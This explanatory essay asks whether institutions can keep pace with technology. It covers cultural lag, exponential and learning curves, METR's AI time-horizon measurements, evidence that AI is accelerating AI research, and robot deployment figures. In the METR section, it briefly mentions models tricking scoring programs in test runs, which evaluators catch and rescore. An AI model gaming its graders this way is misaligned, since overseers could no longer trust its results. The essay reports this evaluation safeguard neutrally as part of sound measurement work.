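# Can society adapt as fast as AI, robotics, neuroscience and space technology advance?

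## What does it mean for technology to outrun adaptation?

For about a century, writers on technology have argued that inventions change faster than the laws, organisations and habits people need to live with them. Recent writers extend the argument to several fields at once, such as artificial intelligence (AI), robotics, neuroscience and spaceflight, and claim that all of these are improving exponentially and that society cannot keep up. "Adaptation" here means changes in laws, organisations, skills and habits that let people gain from a technology and limit its harm. The adaptation lag is the time between a technology becoming usable and these changes taking place.

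Azeem Azhar, a technology writer and former start-up founder, presented a popular version of this idea in the 2021 book *Exponential*. Azhar argued that technology improves exponentially while institutions adapt in small steps, and called the growing distance between them the "exponential gap". Azhar told the venture capital firm NFX that for a technology to count as exponential, what a fixed sum buys must improve by more than 10% a year for many decades. Computer chips easily meet this test, having improved by about 41% a year for 50 years. Azhar put the rate for solar power and battery storage at 18–20%. Around 1900, diesel engines and electricity improved by 1–3% a year, and only for a few years.

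Azhar places companies, governments, laws and social norms on the slow side of the gap. He told a Microsoft podcast in 2021 that institutions are by definition "meant to stand stock still". In an interview with the investment firm Baillie Gifford (2021), he gave the example of mortgage lenders, who charge more to anyone without a salaried job even though gig platforms are moving people out of such jobs.

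### Ogburn and Toffler

The American sociologist William Ogburn described much the same idea in 1922 and called it "cultural lag". He separated material things (houses, machines, factories) from the "adaptive culture" of rules and customs by which people handle them. Inventions accumulate, and each one gives inventors more to combine, so material change tends to speed up. The Society for the History of Technology summarises this as exponential accumulation. Ogburn was more careful. He compared the process with compound interest but explained that the comparison fails, chiefly because some inventions lead to many others and most do not, so growth comes in jumps.

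Ogburn gives ordinary reasons why rules lag behind technology. The people who need a new law often can't pass it themselves. Most American state legislatures in his day met only every two years. Groups also regard their old ways of doing things as morally right, even after the conditions those ways suited have changed.

Ogburn's main example was industrial injury. Under American common law, an injured worker had to sue, and the employer could escape liability by showing that the worker had accepted the risk or been careless, or that a coworker's carelessness had caused the injury. That was tolerable in an economy of farms and hand tools. But by 1870 about 3.5 million men worked in manufacturing, transport and trade, and Ogburn estimated that some 3,500 of them died in accidents that year. No state had a workers' compensation law in force before 1910, and most industrial states didn't have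 one until about 1915. Ogburn estimated that the law lagged behind industrial conditions by roughly half a century.

That lag ends when the law was passed, but its start depends on a judgement about when accidents had become common enough to need one. Ogburn picked 1850–70 after looking at figures such as railway mileage, coal output and industrial employment; a reader who picked 1890 would cut the lag to 25 years. Critics attacked the concept as subjective. According to *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, it survived for a time because it let social scientists take sides while appearing impartial.

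In *Future Shock* (1970), the American writer Alvin Toffler extended the idea of lag from institutions to the human body. He credited Ogburn with showing that parts of society change at different speeds, and added a second mismatch, between how fast the environment changes and how fast people can respond. He described a physiological mechanism in which every novelty sets off a brief alerting reaction, sustained pressure releases stress hormones, and both draw on limited reserves of energy. People pushed past the upper end of their "adaptive range" become confused, then irritable, then apathetic. Toffler considered this a real sickness that already affected a growing number of people.

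Toffler's evidence for future shock was mostly analogy with soldiers under fire, tornado survivors and travellers in unfamiliar countries. He also cited experiments by the Stockholm stress researcher Lennart Levi, in which violent films raised the adrenalin in medical students' urine by 70% on average. But a comedy also raised stress hormones in a second group, and none of this evidence measures how decades of new products affect a population. Toffler conceded that direct data on overstimulation were scarce. The culture writer Ted Gioia also disputes the cause, arguing in *In 1970, Alvin Toffler Predicted the Rise of Future Shock* that the shocks of the 1960s came from people, not machines.

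Azhar, Ogburn and Toffler disagree about what lags behind technology. For Azhar it is institutions in general, for Ogburn the rules suited to a particular material condition, and for Toffler the nervous system. One of these can keep up while another lags, so a country might pass good laws promptly and its citizens might still be exhausted by the pace of change.

### The growth curves

Exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage per period. The quantity then doubles at regular intervals, and the length of that interval is the doubling time, d:

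quantity after time t = start × 2^(t/d)

A quantity that starts at 100 and doubles every two years reaches 100 × 2^5 = 3,200 after ten years. The doubling time for a yearly growth rate g is ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years. At Azhar's 10% threshold, a quantity doubles every 7.3 years and grows to about 17 times its starting value over three decades. At the 41% rate for chips, it doubles every two years and grows to more than 30,000 times its starting value. At 2%, it doubles every 35 years and grows to 1.8 times its starting value.

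Technologies can improve exponentially at very different speeds. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) gathered cost and production figures for 62 technologies, including beer, and found that all of them improved roughly exponentially. The fits ranged from very good to rather poor, and the sample was not random, because it included only technologies with at least ten unbroken years of published data. Still, computing and brewing both follow roughly exponential curves in their data, at different rates.

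Costs also depend on how much of a thing people make. In 1936 the aerospace engineer Theodore Wright noticed that the unit cost of aircraft fell by a steady percentage (about 15%, in Azhar's telling) each time production doubled. This is Wright's law, and the percentage is the learning rate:

unit cost = starting cost × (cumulative output ÷ starting cumulative output)^(−b)

learning rate = 1 − 2^(−b)

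With b = 0.322, the learning rate is 20%, so a product that starts at $100 costs $80 after one doubling of cumulative output and about $51 after three doublings, an eightfold increase in cumulative output.

Solar panels are the standard example. According to Our World in Data's *Learning curves*, cumulative capacity grew from 0.3 megawatts in 1976 to 578,553 megawatts in 2019, almost 21 doublings, while the price per watt fell from $106 to $0.38. It reports a learning rate of 20%, an average over several studies. The two endpoints alone imply about 24%, which suggests how rough these estimates are.

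Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, links progress to time, whereas Wright's law links it to cumulative production. Nagy and colleagues tested both by using data up to a past date to forecast later costs. Wright's law did best, closely followed by a generalised Moore's law, in which costs fall at a constant rate over time. The results were close because the two laws make the same forecast when production grows steadily. If cumulative output doubles every three years and each doubling cuts cost by 20%, cost falls by 20% every three years, as it could under the generalised Moore's law. If demand stalls, Wright's law predicts that costs will fall more slowly, while the generalised Moore's law predicts that they will keep falling at the same rate.

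It is less clear how many technologies behave this way. Our World in Data says most do not, and gives bicycles, fridges and coal power plants as examples. Nagy and colleagues found that all 62 technologies they studied behaved roughly alike. Part of the disagreement is probably about degree, since a cost that falls very slowly is hard to tell from one that does not fall.

An S-curve starts out looking exponential, then slows and levels off at a limit. The usual version is logistic growth, in which the quantity N grows at the rate r × (1 − N/K), where r is the initial growth rate and K is the limit. *Electricity in international comparison* (2025) draws the curve with r = 0.1 and K = 100. At N = 1 the growth rate is 9.9%, close to the exponential rate of 10%. At N = 50 it is 5%, and at N = 90 it is 1%. While N is small, K hardly affects growth, so early data cannot show where the limit lies.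 This is a problem for theories such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns", which holds that progress keeps speeding up.

### Capability, cost, diffusion and social effect

People who say a technology is "growing exponentially" may mean any of four quantities. Capability is what the technology can do under test conditions, whether or not anyone uses it. Cost is its price per unit. Diffusion is its spread through firms, households and countries. Social effect is what it changes in people's lives, such as injuries, wages or working hours.

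In solar power, capability, price and deployment have changed at very different rates. A panel's efficiency can't exceed 100%, so even one that started at 10% could improve at most tenfold. Between 1976 and 2019, the price per watt fell by a factor of about 280, and cumulative capacity rose nearly two-million-fold. The number of watts a dollar could buy doubled about every five years, while cumulative capacity doubled about every two. These figures don't measure the effect on household bills or emissions, which depends on how much coal and gas the panels displaced.

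Azhar's cost figure for solar, 18–20% a year, is higher than two other estimates. Those endpoints imply that watts per dollar improved by about 14% a year, and the Oxford Mathematical Institute puts the yearly fall in module prices at about 10%. Solar still clears the 10% threshold on both, though only just on the Oxford figure. (Twenty per cent is also solar's learning rate, which is easy to mistake for a yearly rate but counts per doubling of output.) After inflation, coal, oil and gas cost about what they did a century ago.

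Diffusion has sped up by most measures. Communications of the ACM reports that the landline telephone took 60 years to reach 80% adoption, against 33 years for electric power, 15 for colour television and 12 for social media. Toffler similarly wrote that American household appliances introduced before 1920 took 34 years on average to reach peak production, while those introduced in 1939–59 took eight. These comparisons somewhat overstate the change, because electric power needed wires into every building, while social media arrived on devices that people already owned. Adoption also has a ceiling, because there are only so many households, but a product can keep improving after everyone has one. *Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion* (2017) draws improvement and diffusion as separate curves, and attributes the flattening of diffusion to market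 saturation.

Social effects can even move in the opposite direction from the technology. Ogburn cited iron and steel plants, making up about a quarter of the American industry, where accidents became about half as frequent between 1912 and 1917 even though the machines were still there. Compensation laws had made accidents expensive for employers, and safety campaigns had begun, though Ogburn thought the laws were only part of the cause.

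### Five claims in one

The thesis that technology outruns adaptation bundles together at least five claims, and any of them could be false while the others hold.

1. **The trends are exponential.** This needs a named quantity whose percentage growth stays roughly constant over the years, and it needs the rate, because 2% and 41% have very different consequences.
2. **They reinforce each other.** In McKinsey's *Author Talks*, Azhar named four families of technology (computing, energy, biology and manufacturing) that open up new possibilities where they meet. Genome sequencing is a good case: its price fell partly because computer storage and processing got cheaper. The test is whether progress in one field raises the rate of progress in another. Neuroscience and space launch are not on Azhar's list, and robotics has no family of its own there, so each needs its own evidence.
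3. **They will last.** Azhar's definition requires decades of improvement, which means that a young technology can qualify only in hindsight. A forecast has to say something about limits.
4. **Adaptation is slower.** This needs a measured lag for a particular law, practice or skill. Legal scholars have a narrower version for regulation, the "pacing problem".
5. **The shortfall does serious harm.** This needs a count of the harm that faster adaptation would have prevented. Ogburn estimated 300,000 fatal industrial accidents among American men from 1870 to 1910, but that is the total, projected backwards from later accident rates. How many of those men an earlier law would have saved, Ogburn could not say.

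The argument that society adapts too slowly is usually presented as a chart in which an exponential curve pulls away from a straight line. Azhar described it this way to NFX, with government as the lower line. Technology can be plotted in a unit such as transistors per dollar, but it is unclear what unit would measure a government's adaptation. Azhar does not give one in a later restatement of the thesis, which mentions legislative cycles and three-year corporate plans. Until someone does, "institutions adapt linearly" is an assertion, and the widening gap follows from how the chart is drawn. Azhar also praises financial regulators in Singapore for letting start-ups experiment under lighter rules in return for information, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that institutions stand still.

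In Ogburn's own figures, the speed of adaptation depends heavily on the unit counted. No state had a workers' compensation law in force before 1910, but five did by the start of 1912, 22 by 1915, and 42 of 48 by 1921. This is an S-curve, with almost no change for decades and then adoption by nearly the whole country in about ten years. Counting the workers covered gives a lower figure, since Ogburn thought the laws in most states reached perhaps 75% of employees at best. The United States also looks slow beside Germany and Austria, which had acted in the 1880s. Toffler recognized the general problem that a rate of change is a number of events in an interval, so somebody has to define the events.

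Toffler observed that time can be used to compare unlike processes, so one way to compare technological change with adaptation is to measure both in years. Suppose a law takes ten years to catch up with the technology it governs. If the technology doubles every two years, it will be 32 times further along after those ten years. At 10% a year it will be 2.6 times further along, and at 2% a year, 1.2 times. The technology blogger Irving Wladawsky-Berger, writing about Azhar's argument, dates lags of decades back to the Industrial Revolution. On this arithmetic, the problem would get worse if technologies advanced faster, even if institutions adapted no more slowly than before.

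The multiple measures only how much capability or cost has changed, and whether that change causes harm depends on what the rule says. A law that sets its threshold at a fixed amount of computing power might go out of date when chips become 32 times faster, but a law on who pays for a factory injury does not go out of date because the machine has a faster control chip.

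## How fast is AI improving?

AI capability has no obvious unit like transistors per chip. Most AI tests give a percentage score, which can't double for long because it stops at 100%. In March 2025 the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) proposed measuring tasks by how long they take skilled people. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate. This length has no upper limit, so it can keep doubling, and METR's chart of it is probably the best-known evidence that AI is improving exponentially.

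### How METR computes a time horizon

METR uses tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each one is self-contained and has a result that a program can score. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure:

1. METR pays professionals, with about five years' relevant experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, it counts as a two-hour task. Where METR has no reliable timings, it relies on estimates.
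2. METR connects an AI model to software that lets it use tools and work through many steps, and runs it six times on every task. Reviewers look for runs in which the model tricked the scoring program, and rescore them.
3. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which gives the chance of success for a task of any length.
4. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% time horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

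With task length on a logarithmic scale, the curve is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting the chance at 80% gives t = h × (1/4)^(1/k). So a model with a 50% horizon of two hours has an 80% horizon of 30 minutes if k is 1, but only 7.5 minutes if k is 0.5.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time people need for a task. Agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) usually finish several times faster. Their chance of success also varies between two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each one. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

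### How quickly the horizon doubles

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, found that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. In January 2026, METR expanded its task set from 170 to 228 and estimated a doubling time of 131 days (about 4.3 months) for models since 2023. On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months on a harder set of tasks (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*).

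| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|
| Models since 2019, original tasks | about 7 months | 3.3 times |
| Models since 2023, enlarged set | 131 days (interval 107–161) | 6.9 times |
| Models since 2024, enlarged set | 89 days | 17 times |
| November 2026, harder set | about 3.6 months | 10 times |

Some of the steady acceleration these figures appear to show comes from the choice of tasks. For models since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days on METR's old task set and 131 days on the enlarged one. For models since 2024, it was 109 and 89 days respectively. The November figure works out at about 110 days, so it doesn't show any speed-up beyond METR's earlier estimates for models since 2024.

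There is better evidence that progress sped up around 2024. *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, by the research group Epoch AI, fitted several curves to four measures of AI capability and checked how well each curve predicted data it had not used. Three of the measures, including METR's horizon, showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI links this to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering.

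The horizons of individual models are much less certain than the trend. METR estimated about 5.3 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with an interval from 2.8 to 12.2. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the estimate for its successor, Opus 4.6, was 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66. Lee explains that METR can find the upper end of a model's range only if the model fails some tasks, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest available. In May 2026 METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It had also timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks in its enlarged set that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest.

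ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis treating the human times as uncertain. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For example, if every task takes people twice as long as METR estimates, every model's horizon doubles but the growth rate stays the same. An error that grows with task length would change the growth rate. This could happen if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test this.

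### Tasks with no answer key

Many critics accept that the horizon is growing but dispute what it measures. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR timed a small sample of people, which he considers biased, and that its tasks leave out much of what makes work difficult. None of the tasks involves interaction with other agents, few involve a scarce resource, and in few do mistakes carry a penalty. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, adds that 50% success is a low bar and that the chart covers only software work.

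METR concedes much of this. It warns that a model with an eight-hour horizon can't do eight hours of an experienced employee's work, because METR's testers started each task with as little context as a new hire would have. It also reports that models score substantially lower when people judge their work as a whole than when a program scores it. On reliability, METR says that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, but that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates.

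A common reply to the critics is that AI will follow the same trend on messy work, only later. Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that METR rated its original tasks for messiness. AI did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate. None of those tasks was as messy as original research, so this is weak evidence about research.

METR tested such work more directly in its November update. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A likely reason is that developers train models heavily by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. This works well for code and mathematics,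 where a program can check the answer, but poorly for choosing a research direction, where the answer may take months to appear.

### Is AI speeding up its own development?

METR's chart covers models that the public can use, while the leading companies have stronger ones in-house. In 2026 METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to find out whether AI was accelerating the company's research. It had access to scores for unreleased models, staff surveys, records of computing use and about 15 interviews, according to the long extracts that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.)

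METR's main public measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). From all its evidence, METR estimated that capabilities on well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast as in the previous period, but said it would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

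METR's best guess is that about 80% of the speed-up comes from Anthropic's use of its own AI, as Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. If the 1.9 figure is right, Anthropic's progress without AI help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before. The speed-up began around when Claude became able to write code alone for hours, which fits METR's guess. METR is also confident that the cause was not faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to build each model. Staff told METR that AI helps mostly by assisting researchers and that its fully autonomous contributions are still smaller.

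Outsiders can't check most of this. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redacted parts include the analysis of possible bottlenecks (slow steps that would limit the whole process). METR could publish its conclusions and disclose that they depended on redacted material, but it couldn't show why it settled on 80%.

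The philosopher Toby Ord disputes the factor of 1.9. One of the later models, Mythos, came from a much larger training run, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump. Allowing for that, Ord gets an acceleration of about 1.4 times. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that METR based its conclusion mainly on evidence other than the test scores, which Anthropic redacted. He may be right, but readers would have to trust evidence they can't see.

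Anthropic may also have been catching up with its rivals, since its acceleration looks smaller when compared with theirs than with its own past. OpenAI's figures also suggest a modest acceleration. The Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch index, the best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch's own estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. That is only 17% faster, though the two periods overlap and the two versions of the index may not match exactly. However, the economist Karthik Tadepalli, who expected to cast doubt on METR's result, was convinced by it after checking it against public data.

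Two other economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, have a rival explanation, which the technology writer Ramez Naam summarises in *The Real World vs the Graphs*. They find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to account for much of the acceleration, and they leave open how much came from AI. METR's finding on training compute rules out that input, but spending on staff, data and experiments could still have contributed. METR argues that a burst of hiring or a large new supply of data could have started the speed-up but not sustained it for a year. The two explanations may also overlap, because spending on running AI agents is itself an input. The evidence that Anthropic sped up is currently considerably stronger than the evidence for what caused it.

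### Naam's objection

Naam's main argument is that benchmarks overstate what AI can do at work by a large and growing margin. OpenAI and Google have published data on how often their agents complete internal research tasks of different lengths. Naam uses these data to estimate the 80% time horizon, which is the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time. He puts it at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

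Naam converts benchmark scores on the Epoch index into time horizons, using a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. The results are roughly nine hours, which is 33 times the OpenAI figure, and six hours, which is 41 times the Google figure. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, overshoots by a factor of more than 100. Naam blames the way people build benchmarks, because tests that a program can mark as pass or fail favour clear-cut tasks, even within computer science.

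A 33-fold gap would not matter much if real-world horizons doubled as fast as benchmark horizons. It equals about five doublings, which would take 18 months at METR's latest rate. Naam accepts this arithmetic but argues that real-world horizons are falling further behind, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October, the success rate of the company's agents rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate also varied widely by type of work: agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. Google DeepMind's chart, published with the release of its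 Gemini Argon model, covers a single period, so it doesn't show a trend.

Naam's comparison doesn't quite match like with like, for several reasons:

- **Human times.** METR's testers had never seen the task before, and Naam notes that a specialist might be up to ten times faster. OpenAI's estimates concern its own research work, presumably done by people who know its systems. Allowing for the full factor of ten would shrink the gaps from 33 and 41 times to about three and four.
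- **Requests.** A benchmark task has a solution and clear instructions, whereas a colleague's request may be ambiguous or impossible. Naam raised the OpenAI figure to allow for this and for faulty tools. He describes only that figure as adjusted, so the difference between OpenAI and Google may mean little.
- **Choice of tasks.** METR gives every model the same tasks, but OpenAI's researchers choose what to delegate. OpenAI warns that these choices may have changed as its models improved, which could push the trend in either direction.
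- **Benchmark estimates.** Naam's nine and six hours are conversions from another index. METR's own 80% figure for Claude Mythos Preview, from early 2026, was four hours.

The choice of an 80% success rate also matters a great deal. OpenAI's two bands are enough for a rough version of METR's calculation, with the bands placed at 2.8 and 5.7 hours, their midpoints on a logarithmic scale:

| OpenAI's internal tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
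|---|---|---|
| 50% time horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

On these numbers, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to METR's trend, while the 80% horizon barely changed. A curve through two points is crude, and the 80% row is extrapolated well beyond them, so the match with Naam's adjusted 16 minutes is partly luck. But the pattern supports Naam's point about slow growth at 80%, and shows how much that point depends on the choice of threshold.

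One possible reason for the difference is that some requests fail however short they are. Suppose 15% of requests are impossible because of bad instructions or broken tools. Agents would then have to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, so a better model could improve a lot on long tasks without extending its 80% horizon much. Naam's adjustment is meant to remove this effect, and the result depends on how many requests are actually impossible.

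From my reading of METR's page, the best defence of the benchmarks is that METR never expected one time horizon to apply to all work.

It expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks, so a 33-fold gap is within its predicted range. This answers the complaint about the level but not the one about growth in the 80% horizon, because METR's evidence that the 50% and 80% horizons rise together comes from its own tasks.

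Which threshold matters in practice depends on the consequences of a failure. A 50% success rate on a two-hour task is useful if a researcher can see at once that an agent has failed, because the agent can easily be run again. It is much less useful if someone has to check the work line by line. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that OpenAI's agents often need close supervision, because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take substantial effort to correct.

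### Who supplies the ideas

Success rates on delegated tasks don't show whether people or AI came up with the ideas. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that OpenAI also interviewed researchers about the main ideas behind two recent models. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the researchers who worked on pretraining (the first stage of building a model) credited people with every central idea and said AI helped carry them out. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they described working out ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. Researchers in later training and safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named for both models.

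These accounts come from OpenAI's own staff, but they fit METR's results on judgement. Some researchers said agents lack "research taste" and produce poor work that needs close review. Even so, 27 of 28 respondents to an internal poll preferred the newest in-house model to a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their lead in ideas for long. If judgement and coding skill improve separately, two models with the same benchmark score could perform very differently at work. That would be a problem for any method, including Naam's, that converts an index into a task length.

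The measures differ less on the rate of improvement than on the level. On tasks that a program can check, the 50% horizon has been doubling every three to four and a half months. In OpenAI's internal data, the doubling time for its own research work appears to be about five months. The level ranges from minutes to more than a day, depending on the task, the success rate and whose working time is used as the measure. METR found that current models fall short on work that depends on judgement, but a single round of results isn't enough to calculate a doubling time.

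## How fast are robots improving and spreading?

Factories worldwide had about 5 million industrial robots in use in 2025, up 9% on the year before, according to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) by the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade association. They installed more than 600,000 that year, up 11%. Sales of professional service robots, which carry goods, guide visitors or clean floors, rose 24% to almost 250,000, according to IFR's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026).

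One year of growth is a poor guide to a trend, though. Factories installed 542,076 industrial robots in 2024, which was 2% fewer than in 2022, as the Daily Guardian's *Global industrial robot use doubles in a decade* reports from IFR's previous count. The doubling time therefore depends heavily on the period:

| Measure | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots in use | 2024–25 | 9% | 8 years |
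| Industrial robots in use | 2018–25 | at least 10% | under 7 years |
| Industrial robots installed | 2024–25 | 11% | 6.6 years |
| Industrial robots installed | 2022–25 | about 3% | about 25 years |
| Industrial robots installed | 2014–24 | at least 7% | under 10 years |
| Professional service robots sold | 2024–25 | 24% | 3.2 years |

The service-robot row is the least reliable. IFR's *Sales of Service Robots up 30% Worldwide* gives a count of more than 205,000 of these robots for 2023. Its *Service Robots See Global Growth Boom* gives almost 200,000 for 2024, yet reports a 9% rise. IFR samples a different set of suppliers every year and discourages comparisons between its reports. With that caveat, the raw counts grew by about 10% a year from 2023 to 2025.

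China accounted for nearly all the growth in factory robot installations in 2025. It installed 354,000 robots that year, 59% of the world total and almost 60,000 more than in 2024. The world total also rose by about 60,000, so installations in all other countries combined barely changed. The United States installed 12% more, but Japan installed 19% fewer and Germany 8% fewer.

South Korea may already be near the top of an S-curve in robot adoption. It has 1,066 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers, against a world average of 152, according to IFR's *New World Robotics Data* (2026). Its installations have stayed around 31,000 a year since 2019, though IFR thinks new investment by carmakers could end that plateau in 2027. Worldwide, IFR forecasts 806,000 installations in 2029, or growth of 7–8% a year, so it does not expect an acceleration.

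### From programmed arms to learned movement

Most factory robots repeat movements that an engineer has specified. *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for Epoch AI (Rivière and Denain, 2026), gives the example of an arm that welds the same joint on a car frame thousands of times. This works because the factory delivers every frame to the same spot.

Newer robots run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction in words into movements. Many of the training examples come from people steering a robot through a task by remote control (teleoperation). The model learns which movements go with which images, so the robot can at least attempt a task in a place it wasn't programmed for.

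Tech Times' *Figure AI's Helix-02 Robots Complete Full 8-Hour Autonomous Shifts* (2026) describes how one such system, built by the American start-up Figure, divides the work between neural networks. A vision-language model trained on internet data selects the robot's next action seven to nine times a second. A faster network turns that selection into commands for 35 joints, 200 times a second. In January 2026 Figure added a third network for balance and walking, trained on more than 1,000 hours of human movement. Figure says this network replaced 109,000 lines of hand-written code.

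### Success rates in unfamiliar places

*RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how well these models work. It compared eight AI systems in September and October 2026 at 124 sites, including homes, offices, food courts and factories. A tester made up a task from whatever objects were at hand, and two systems attempted it in turn on the same robot. The tester didn't know which system was which. The three general-purpose AI models did about as well as the five vision-language-action models.

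None of the systems had practised the tasks, and over 5,699 comparisons, none completed more than 13% of its tasks in any of six categories, such as stacking or opening and closing objects. The success rate was 30.7% on tasks that testers rated 1–4 out of 10 for difficulty, and 0.4% on those they rated 9 or 10.

To measure the effect of further training, Nguyen and colleagues also trained the five vision-language-action models on 100 demonstrations of each of 20 tasks, recorded on the same robot in the same place, and then tested each model 25 times on every task. The best model averaged 82% on a cheap single arm, 84% on a research-grade arm and 94% on a two-armed robot. On a humanoid, Unitree's G1, no model completed any of the five tasks even once. Results also varied widely between tasks. One model opened a drawer on every attempt but never put a marker in its holder.

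The practised and unpractised tasks were different, so the gap between 13% and 82–94% doesn't cleanly measure the effect of practice. But the gap is large enough that I expect most of it would remain in a fairer comparison.

Simulated tests support the same conclusion. eWeek's *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*, citing Stanford's AI Index, reports that the best method scored 89.4% on RLBench, a set of controlled tasks, while the best team fully completed only 12.4% of tasks on BEHAVIOR-1K, which covers 1,000 household activities. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* describes the 12.4% as success on real household tasks, but BEHAVIOR-1K is also simulated. In *X2Real* (2026), all four models tested did worse when conditions differed from those in training.

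### Hours of unattended work

In May 2026 Figure livestreamed its humanoids turning packages so that the barcode faced down. It had planned an eight-hour shift but let the test continue. After 64 hours the robots had handled more than 80,000 packages, according to techAU's *Figure’s fleet of Humanoid Robots just sorted 80,000 packages in 64 hours*. That is one every 2.9 seconds, about the pace of a person. Rivière and Denain judged that Figure's robot was roughly four times slower than a worker in an earlier one-hour demonstration of package handling, so this is a big improvement on one job.

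However, the conditions were favourable. The test took place in Figure's own building, on a belt that kept returning the same packages. Fox News' *Humanoid robots work nonstop in package test* explains that the robots took turns, and that another could take over when one needed maintenance. The package count also includes mistakes. Money.bg's *Хуманоидни роботи вече са на пълно работно време в склад* describes a robot letting a carton through the wrong way round. Figure says nobody steered the robots remotely, but a livestream can't prove that.

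Robots that look less human have a better record in real warehouses. Amazon's Vulcan arm picks and stows thousands of kinds of goods, and Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads boxes from containers. Based on interviews with roboticists, Rivière and Denain estimate that reliability in such deployments is above 99%. But Vulcan still calls a person when it can't handle an item, and an employee has to bring Stretch to the right place before it can start.

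### Who buys humanoids

Humanoids are spreading faster than factory arms, but estimates of their number vary widely. For 2025, IFR gives about 7,000, counting only robots taller than 140 cm and meant for commercial or professional work. The consultancy Omdia estimated 13,000, according to Xinhua's *Chinese firms lead global humanoid robot production in 2025* (2026), and Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimated 16,000. The counts for the first half of 2026 are further apart:

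- Smart Analytics Global counted about 19,100, or 3.7 times as many as a year earlier, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026).
- Counterpoint Research counted more than 22,000, nearly four times as many as a year earlier, according to The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026).
- IDC counted nearly 25,000, or 5.3 times as many, according to Gasgoo's *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1* (2026).
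- The head of a Chinese industry body gave a figure of more than 40,000 for China alone, as Liao (2026) reports in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*.

Part of the disagreement is over what counts as a humanoid. Unitree, which makes walking robots, objects to its rival AgiBot counting wheeled models as humanoids, according to El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026).

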